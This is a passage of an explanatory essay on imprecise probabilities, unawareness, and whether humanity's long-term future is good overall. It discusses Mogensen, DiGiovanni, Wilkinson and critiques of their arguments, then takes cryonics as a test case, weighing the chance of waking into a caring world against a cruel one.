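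He then applies the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the person's set. When neither option meets this test, the person may choose either. Mogensen thinks that a reasonable set would include some distributions under which the wishes have the higher expected value. If so, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets.

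He admits that he can't prove that the set must be so wide, and he doesn't insist that the maximality rule is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. But he says he knows of no convincing decision theory that supports those rankings, takes the long-term future seriously and doesn't understate how uncertain we are.

The maximality rule has an odd consequence, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the rule allows a person to refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

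A stricter rule, which judges every option by its lowest expected value, avoids this. It would suit the pessimist, because an unknown future would always count as the worst the evidence allows. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it. An optimist who judged every option by its highest expected value would face the same objection.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

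In 2025 DiGiovanni, whose review of how horrors could arise appeared earlier, extended the problem to nearly every attempt to improve the world. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, a call for critiques of his argument, he concludes that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare actions, so someone who cares impartially about everyone cannot justifiably say which action does more good.

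*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* restates the standard with which the argument begins. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need to expect, in some sense, that idealised versions of ourselves who could add up all the possible consequences would give the preferred action the higher expected value.

DiGiovanni then argues that we can't meet this standard, because we can only describe outcomes too broadly to value them. "Humans settle the galaxy" could describe a civilisation of saints or one of slaveholders, and if we divide it into narrower descriptions, each is still vague.

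We also can't assume that outcomes nobody has thought of resemble the ones we know about, because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. Some projects that seemed good have looked worse after people discovered an outcome they hadn't considered. For example, early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found companies that build it.

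DiGiovanni concludes that any single number we gave to an action's value would be arbitrary. An honest estimate would be a range, and if the range includes both gains and losses, we can't say whether the action is better than doing nothing.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Benevolent humans shape the future | 70 to 75 |
| AI that has escaped human control shapes it | 40 to 65 |
| Malevolent humans shape it | 0 to 30 |

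Suppose a project shifts 10 percentage points of probability from the AI to benevolent humans, and 1 point from the AI to malevolent humans. With the most favourable values, the change in expected value is 0.10 × (75 − 40) + 0.01 × (30 − 40) = 3.4. With the least favourable, it is 0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15. So the project could do harm even though we know exactly how it changes the probabilities, and it shifts ten times as much probability to benevolent humans as to malevolent ones.

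This is different from thinking that the project's benefits and harms are equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement would make the project better than not doing it. Here, adding 0.01 to every outcome would not settle the question, because the range would still include both gains and losses.

DiGiovanni doesn't think unawareness undermines everyday decisions. We don't worry that a sandwich will have some terrible effect we have never imagined, because we understand roughly how sandwiches affect us and have eaten many of them. We have no such experience of the distant future.

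His argument is about choosing between actions, and only part of it applies to the belief that things will be fine. The optimist isn't recommending anything, so the standard for preferring one action to another doesn't apply. But the optimist still has to assign values to coarse outcomes, such as "civilisation recovers", which is at least as vague as "humans settle the galaxy", and to allow for outcomes nobody has imagined.

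In one respect, judging whether the future will probably be tolerable is easier than comparing two charities. The comparison may require knowing whether one charity changes the risk of extinction by a billionth, while the optimist needs to know only that intolerable futures have a total probability below one half. Similarly, someone can be confident that a war will end without knowing whether an extra cigarette will lengthen or shorten it.

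### What the critics say

One critic, who defends acting on precise best guesses, replies that unawareness affects everyone. We can't list all the ways a sandwich might harm us, yet we eat it. Geopolitical forecasters can't list every way a war might end, but they still predict better than chance. The critic sees no point at which forecasting suddenly becomes impossible as we look from next year's politics to the distant future. Mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so people may have good reasons they can't yet explain.

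This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a judgement is worthless unless we can justify it formally. It is less convincing about the distant future, because forecasters and mathematicians have had a chance to improve their intuitions by finding out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about the next million years. Although predictions become less reliable gradually, they can still end up no better than chance.

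The critic also thinks that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. Suppose there are two hidden piles of objects, and we know almost nothing about either. We would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but the critic thinks it reasonable to give them the same expected weight. This is plausible for the piles because we have hardly any reason to favour either, but it is less plausible when there are many strong reasons on each side, as with the effects of a larger population.

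In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay about adding third options and mixtures of actions to the comparison. The two bets on rain show why mixtures can matter, since neither bet is clearly worth taking alone but the pair is. Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially shared second prize. Vinding's essay appeals to degrees of justification, while Impartial Partially's defends a version of "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects we can't assess and deciding based on the rest.

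Bracketing would let someone give bednets because they save children, whatever effect the bednets have on the population in a thousand years. DiGiovanni mainly doubts such proposals because we can group effects in many ways, and which action is recommended depends on the grouping. Bracketing would also be little use to the optimist, because someone who sets aside every future they can't assess is no longer talking about the future as a whole, however confident they may feel about the futures that remain.

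Other entries disputed the standard that the argument begins with. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that we may have indirect ways to work out what we would conclude if we were better informed. A patient who can't read a scan may still have good reason to expect that a radiologist would recommend surgery. Another entrant compared the altruist to a weak chess player, who can have good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. But the patient knows that radiologists have a good record, and even weak players have seen games lost because the king was exposed.

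*The Learning Trap* simulates agents with precise and imprecise probabilities to move the debate beyond intuitions. A simulation can show which agents do better in a given world. But its designer has to decide what surprises that world contains, and the dispute is largely about what surprises to expect in the real world.

The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on these ideas. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds and that a further prize of up to $50,000 was not awarded. Two of the three judges had published arguments for this kind of cluelessness, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument withstood the criticism.

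### How a range of probabilities can change the verdict

Suppose that there are only two possible futures, a good one worth 1 and a horror worth −100, and that an empty world is worth 0. If p is the probability of the horror, the expected value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

Suppose also that the evidence tells us only that p is between 0.01% and 10%.

| Probability of the horror | Expected value |
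|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.99 |
| 0.1% | +0.90 |
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 10% | −9.1 |

The expected value is zero when p is 1/101, or just under 1%. The range of possible futures is better than an empty world if p is lower than that and worse if p is higher. Someone who can't narrow that range has no grounds for saying whether it is better or worse.

Choosing the middle of the range doesn't help, because there is more than one middle. The number halfway between 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which gives an expected value of about −4.1. But 0.32% is also in the middle, because it is about 32 times the lowest figure and about one thirty-second of the highest, and it gives an expected value of about +0.68. Choosing between them would decide the question without adding any evidence.

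Evidence could decide between optimism and pessimism by narrowing the range of possible values for p. Every remaining value would support optimism if someone showed that p was below 0.5%, or pessimism if a catastrophe removed so many safeguards that p had to be above 2%.

As in the earlier examples, a good future is still the most likely one, with a probability of at least 90% throughout the range. The uncertainty affects only claims about whether the future is good overall, and it is as much a problem for pessimists as for optimists. Being unable to rule out a 10% chance of horror gives us reason to doubt that the future is good overall. But we can't rule out a 0.01% chance either, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to believe that the future is bad overall.

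Unawareness makes the sign of the expected value in this example harder to determine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the future will be something nobody has thought of, with an average value between −5 and +2. In the other 80% of cases, suppose we know that p, the probability of the familiar horror, is 0.1%. The familiar futures then contribute 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to the expected value, and the unfamiliar ones contribute between −1 and +0.4. The total is between −0.28 and +1.12, so the sign is uncertain again even though we know p exactly.

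If the unfamiliar futures have a 20% chance in total, the chance of a good future would still be about 80% even if all of them were intolerable. The 20% estimate may be reasonable for the next thirty years, but it would have been a poor one for a medieval person thinking about the next thousand.

### Whether the future has an expected value at all

Each probability distribution discussed so far gives the future a definite expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the right distribution may not, even if every possible future has a finite value.

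The difficulty is easiest to see in an invented gamble called the Pasadena game. It has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying −2, a 1/8 chance of paying 8/3, a 1/16 chance of paying −4, and so on without end. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The running total approaches 0.69 if we add the terms in this order. It approaches 1.04 if we take two gains for every loss, and other orders can give any total we like. This happens because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The possible outcomes of a gamble have no natural order, so no total is the right one.

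Wilkinson thinks humanity's future may be like this. He imagines that people spread out until they live in many isolated groups, perhaps around distant stars. Each group may die out or found another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Most such histories end fairly soon, but a few become enormous. Total value is roughly proportional to the number of groups and how long they last, and it may be positive or negative, because life in the groups may be good or miserable. In the simplest case, for large values, the probability density of a future with value v is proportional to

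1 / |v|^(3/2).

Huge futures are improbable under this formula, but not improbable enough to offset their size. The contribution of good futures with values up to V to the expected value grows with the square root of V. If V is a hundred times higher, they contribute about ten times as much, so their total contribution is infinite. The bad futures contribute minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

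One objection is that civilisation can't keep growing forever. Wilkinson agrees that this may be true, but replies that we don't know it is. If there is even a tiny probability that his model is right, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, because a tiny share of infinity is still infinite. He gives the same answer to the objection that a disaster might destroy every group at once. Another objection is that people prefer happiness to misery, so good futures should be more likely than bad ones. This changes their proportions, but good and bad futures both still contribute infinite amounts to the expected value.

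Wilkinson is less confident about a simpler argument, that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game itself. He suggests that we may know nobody will, or that we needn't give a positive probability to every gamble we can imagine. A sceptic could say something similar about civilisations that grow without limit, although Wilkinson thinks his model is much harder to dismiss.

One can also deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives. If there is a limit to how good or bad the future can be, its expected value is always defined. Wilkinson considers a related idea, risk aversion, in which each further increase in value counts for less. This can solve the problem, but he thinks it strange to choose an attitude to risk for that reason alone.

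He prefers to extend the theory of expected value. He leaves out equal shares of probability at the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expected value of the rest, and repeats this with smaller and smaller shares. If good and bad futures are perfectly balanced, the result is 0, the same as for an empty world. But the future is infinitely better than an empty world if huge futures are even slightly more likely to be good than bad, and infinitely worse if they are slightly more likely to be bad.

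This repair doesn't help someone who can't assess the distant future, because the answer depends entirely on whether the largest and least familiar futures tend to be good or bad. This sensitivity may also be a reason to doubt that value is unlimited. But the future could have no expected value and still probably be tolerable, just as a gamble can have a 99% chance of a good outcome and no expected value.

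### What we can still do

We can still judge what a piece of evidence supports. In an earlier example, a catastrophe was thirty times as likely in a fragile world as in a stable one. Suppose someone can say only that the probability of living in a fragile world is between 1% and 50%. After a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises the lower figure to 23% and the upper one to 97%. The range is still very wide, but every probability in it has risen, so survivors would have reason to be more worried than before, even if they couldn't say how worried to be.

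We can also set limits on some probabilities. A worldwide tyranny requires a regime that dominates the world, so if the chance of such a regime is at most 5%, the chance of a horror caused by one is at most 5% too. These limits are only as reliable as the reasoning behind them, and a limit on one mechanism doesn't cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Still, showing that each known mechanism is very unlikely would narrow the range of plausible probabilities.

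Some precautions are worth taking whichever probability in the range is correct. In the two-outcome example, suppose a precaution reduces value by 0.001 and turns one horror in ten into a good future. If p is the probability of a horror, the expected benefit is 0.1 × p × 101, or 10.1p. This is about 1 if p is 10%, and 0.00101 if p is only 0.01%, which is still slightly more than the value lost. The precaution is therefore worthwhile throughout the range, although we can't tell from the range whether the future as a whole is better than an empty world.

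Precautions against extinction are harder to justify in this way. A store of seeds might save humanity after a nuclear winter, but whether that would be good depends on what the survivors and their descendants would do. A rule that prevents one person from commanding an entire army could make horrors less likely without much affecting whether humanity survives, so we can support it without deciding whether humanity's survival would be good.

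Even then, the precaution has to work roughly as intended, and some might not, for example the world government that Caplan feared. If a precaution might increase the probability of a horror by as much as it might reduce it, its benefit could be negative, and DiGiovanni's problem applies again.

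## A test case: revival in an unknown future

Cryonics is the practice of storing a person's body or brain at a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Anyone considering it has to decide whether they would want to wake up in a world they know almost nothing about. According to Story, cryonics organisations have preserved hundreds of people, and thousands more intend to follow. One of these organisations, Alcor in Arizona, charges at least $80,000 for the head alone and $200,000 for the whole body, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most members pay through life insurance. Apart from embryos, nobody has revived a human from such temperatures.

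Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who first seriously proposed cryonics, argued in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". If revival fails, the person stays dead, as they would have anyway, but if it works, they may gain a great deal. Wait But Why's *Why Cryonics Makes Sense* compares the choice to being offered an untested parachute on a plane that is certain to crash. Moen (2015) argues in *The case for cryonics* that even a small chance of success can make the choice rational, because burial and cremation offer none.

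*Cryoethics* (Shaw, 2009) calls this the Cryonic Wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because they could gain everything and lose nothing. Shaw thinks the cryonic version is more persuasive because it costs only money and doesn't require belief.

| Choice | If revival would fail | If revival would work |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Dead | Alive again |
| Burial or cremation | Dead | Dead |

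Leaving aside the cost, preservation in this table is never worse than burial and sometimes better, which decision theorists call weak dominance. An argument from dominance needs no probabilities, so it would work even for someone who had no idea what the future would be like. But the table omits revivals that turn out badly, as does the similar comparison in the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*.

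### Story's objection

Story's objection fills in the missing entry with the Trap Situations from the first section, in which a person's life will never again be worth living and the person has no way out.

1. Preserved people have little control over who revives them, when, or into what conditions.
2. They might wake up in a Trap Situation.
3. A bad enough Trap Situation is worse than being dead.
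4. This is a live possibility, with some evidence behind it, and not just a logical one.
5. Burial and cremation cannot lead to a Trap Situation.
6. So preservation can turn out worse than burial, and does not dominate it.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Story agrees that we can ignore some traps. For example, we might be living in a computer simulation whose makers punish people for choosing cryonics, but we have no evidence for it. He also sets aside a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion, because that is hardly different from no revival.

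He gives two examples of traps that he thinks we can't ignore. In one, researchers keep a revived person alive for painful study because the person is a rare source of knowledge about the past. In the other, a company copies the person's mind into a virtual world and won't let its profitable residents leave. The virtual world runs at 10,000 times normal speed, so fifty years outside would feel like 500,000 years of unbearable tedium.

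The first example is more convincing, because people have often harmed others when it was useful to them. The second is possible, but each added detail makes it less probable. It requires that uploading works, that the copy is conscious and counts as the same person, and that the company behaves as described.

If either trap has any real chance of happening, the dominance argument fails. The bet may still be a good one, but we need probabilities to tell. Suppose preservation gives someone a 6% chance of a good revival and a 0.1% chance of a trap, and that every other outcome is about as good as being dead. Ignoring costs, the bet is favourable if the trap is less than 60 times as bad as the good revival is good.

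That threshold would still be 60 if both chances were a hundred times smaller. The usual complaint that cryonics almost certainly won't work is therefore relevant to whether it is worth the money, but not to whether revival is something to hope for. By the same reasoning, Ettinger's remark that even slim odds would be worth taking depends on good revivals outweighing bad ones.

Story takes no position on whether they do. He says only that someone who thinks traps are unlikely has to argue for it, and that very cautious people may reasonably decline. One reader of *You Only Live Twice*, an essay in which Yudkowsky urges people to sign up, wrote that even a small chance of waking in a horrible world put them off.

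Shaw calls the possible benefits "virtually infinite", because a revived person might live forever. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, give a more modest figure for a life without ageing. If the chance of dying stayed at 0.13% a year, as it is for Americans aged about 30, life expectancy would be 1/0.0013, or roughly 770 years. They conclude that these later years would matter more to someone than the next hundred, assuming that life then will not be far better or far worse per year than life now.

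That assumption is a normal-world prior about welfare, and it makes terrible revivals unlikely. Without it, the technology that could make a good revival very long could do the same for a bad one. Story's 500,000 years in the trap are about 650 times as long as the good life's 770 years. If each year in the trap were as bad as a year of the good life is good, the ratio of harm to benefit would also be about 650, far above the threshold of 60. But a happy upload could last just as long, so length alone favours neither side.

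Story's second objection also counts against confident pessimists. Living in the distant future would probably change what a person wants as well as what they know. Someone from 400 BC could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would have been. We are in a similar position with the distant future, so we can't simply count revival as a benefit or a harm. Story adds that curiosity about the future can still be a good reason to choose preservation.

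### Who would do the reviving

The usual reply to Story is that a terrible society wouldn't bother to revive anyone. The forum post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* reports that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute both gave this answer. Yudkowsky warns elsewhere that nothing in physics limits how bad things can get, but he offers moral progress as a reason for hope. People once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as part of life, and he hopes that future people will value lives more than we do.

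Alcor also has a plan for who will revive its members. It requires most trustees of its patient care funds to have a close relative or partner in storage, and it expects members to revive their friends, who will then revive theirs. Preserved people would then have someone who cares about them to revive them, provided every step in the chain succeeds. If there were ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is about 35%.

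If the chain breaks, the outcome depends on strangers. Indifferent strangers would usually do nothing, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) mentions that future people may have no interest in revival. Preserved people would then be no worse off than if their families had buried them.

The danger comes from indifferent people who have a use for preserved people. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, an online discussion, one participant doubts that anyone would revive old minds for labour when they could make new ones that didn't object. That is a good point about labour, but not about every use. Another participant notes that someone has to be the first attempted revival, which requires a preserved person. Historians who wanted specimens would also need preserved people, though each would be less valuable if thousands were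 available.

Digital copying would make it much easier to use people carelessly. A participant imagines brain scans that anyone can download, which students run to practise programming and companies run to rank web pages. A careless society might run a million copies of someone whom a caring society might revive only once. How much the original person should worry about those copies depends on whether they count as that person's future. Gustafsson and Kosonen must also answer this question when they add up the value of uploaded lives.

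Hostile revivers would need a motive, and one participant suggests punishment. Some people today might want to see a slaveholder suffer if one were still alive, and later generations may feel the same about people who ate meat. So a society could be more dangerous to us because it is stricter than ours about right and wrong. But it would also have to believe in punishing people for what was normal in their time, and many societies that condemn their ancestors would not believe in that.

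Even kind revivers could make mistakes. Story points out that the virtual world might have sound protective reasons for forbidding its residents to leave, and that the rule might harm only the few who came from another age. The writer who wanted conditions for reawakening feared such misguided benevolence more than selfishness.

Thau (2020) argues in *Cryonics for all?* that governments should consider promoting cryonics, but regards the risk that revivers would make people suffer as the most serious objection. *Cryonics Wager* (2025) argues that this risk is lower for people who are talented and kind. That seems right if future people choose whom to welcome, but talent could also attract revivers who want to exploit it.

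### Ordinary risks and advance instructions

Defenders of preservation also point out that ordinary life carries a risk of terrible outcomes. Story's own examples of Trap Situations include some people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and prisoners under torture. But someone choosing between preservation and burial has already run those risks, and the choice doesn't change them, so this reply can't restore the claim that preservation dominates burial.

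It does help against anyone who says that no chance of a trap is acceptable, since people routinely accept small risks of disaster for a longer life, as when they agree to major surgery. But surgeons have records of how often operations go wrong, while the chance of a trap after revival is at best an imprecise probability. Ordinary traps also end within a human lifespan, and their victims may have relatives or courts to help them, while someone revived by hostile strangers might have neither.

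The online discussion began with a proposal for an "out-clause" to reduce the risk. Before death, a person would list circumstances in which the organisation should end their preservation, such as when a malevolent dictator's army is about to take over the world. The organisation would then act before anyone dangerous could revive them.

Participants found several ways this could fail. An AI might seize control too quickly for anyone to respond, or a new law might forbid the organisation to act. After thousands of years, people might no longer be able to read the instructions. One participant preferred to ask for a delay, because a bad period might pass and ending preservation would prevent revival in the better future that followed.

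Alcor lets members state their preferences about revival, although people who have dealt with it disagree about which conditions it accepts. An Alcor representative quoted in the post about reawakening said that Alcor can't guarantee to follow these preferences. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* promises good-faith efforts to respect members' choices, but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply. Alcor may also transfer a body to another organisation, whose good faith it doesn't guarantee, or end a preservation regardless of what the member wanted. Alcor could therefore act on an out-clause, but the member couldn't force it to do so.

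Such instructions work best while caring people are in charge and can see the danger coming. Indifferent custodians might follow them because ending storage saves money, but would probably ignore them if they had a use for the body. Hostile custodians would have no reason to follow them.

Partial protection could still be worth having. Suppose an out-clause would prevent half of the traps in the earlier example, but would also prevent one in ten good revivals by mistake. The chance of a good revival would fall from 6% to 5.4%, and the chance of a trap from 0.1% to 0.05%. The bet would be favourable as long as the trap was less than 108 times as bad as the good revival was good, compared with 60 times without the clause. Someone who thought the trap was 80 times as bad should refuse preservation without the clause but accept it with the clause.

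### How the route to a future changes what to expect there

The claim that only a good society would revive people relies on revival being evidence about the society. A person who woke up would learn something about the world before opening their eyes, because some worlds are more likely than others to revive people. A catastrophe is also evidence about the world that follows it, but it may be evidence of a worse one. The next table starts with one set of invented beliefs about the future and updates it separately on each piece of evidence.

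| Future world | Belief before | Chance of revival there | Belief after revival | Chance that a catastrophe came first | Belief after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 60% | 10% | 88% | 5% | 25% |
| Indifferent | 35% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 58% |
| Cruel | 5% | 2% | 1.5% | 40% | 17% |

The prior chance of a cruel world is 5%. It falls to 1.5% for someone who wakes from preservation and rises to 17% for someone who has lived through a catastrophe. Someone who expected a normal future in both cases because the world has always been normal would be ignoring the evidence from what happened to them.

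The favourable result depends on caring worlds reviving people five times as often as cruel ones. If cruel worlds had a use for preserved people and revived 20% of them, the chance of a cruel world after revival would be 13%, higher than before. A case for optimism therefore has to show how much more often kind people would revive us than cruel people would, not only that kind people would want to.

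Revival most clearly indicates a world with advanced technology. A preserved brain needs a steady supply of liquid nitrogen, and Shaw expects that a collapse of civilisation would probably thaw everyone in storage. Revived people can therefore be fairly sure that they haven't woken in a collapsed civilisation, but less sure that they aren't under a tyranny or a hostile AI, since either could keep the factories running.

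Someone in the online discussion suggests the opposite kind of selection. A society with no interest in people from the past might revive them only after a war or an asteroid had killed most of its own members. The disaster would have to leave both the storage sites and some very advanced medicine intact, which an engineered disease might do but most collapses wouldn't.

If someone were revived and learned that a catastrophe had happened, the two pieces of evidence would partly cancel out. In the table's example, the chances would be about 62% for a caring world, 29% for an indifferent one and 8% for a cruel one. This assumes that a catastrophe doesn't change how likely each kind of world is to revive people, which is doubtful if a collapse would thaw the bodies.

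Another participant objects that, if we live in a multiverse, people who sign up for cryonics will mostly find themselves surviving in worlds where few others do, while people who don't will survive only where something has saved almost everyone. This may be true of the average world in which each group survives, but it is a poor reason not to sign up. Signing up adds some futures in which a person survives, without making a general rescue less likely. The question is whether those added futures are better than being dead.

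How societies treat people who can't repay them would help show whether societies that revive people are likely to be kind. Hospitals already treat unconscious strangers, which is encouraging, and laws giving preserved people rights would be more encouraging. A trade in brain scans, or experiments on preserved people without their consent, would suggest that people who are useful are more likely to be revived than people who are loved.

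Historians could test whether catastrophes select for worse worlds by comparing places that suffered a disaster with similar places that escaped, and seeing which were more cruelly governed a century later. The Black Death suggests that the answer will vary from place to place. The comparison would also have to separate the effects of a disaster from its causes, because a badly governed country may be more likely to suffer one. But a link in either direction would be evidence for someone trying to work out what kind of world they are in.
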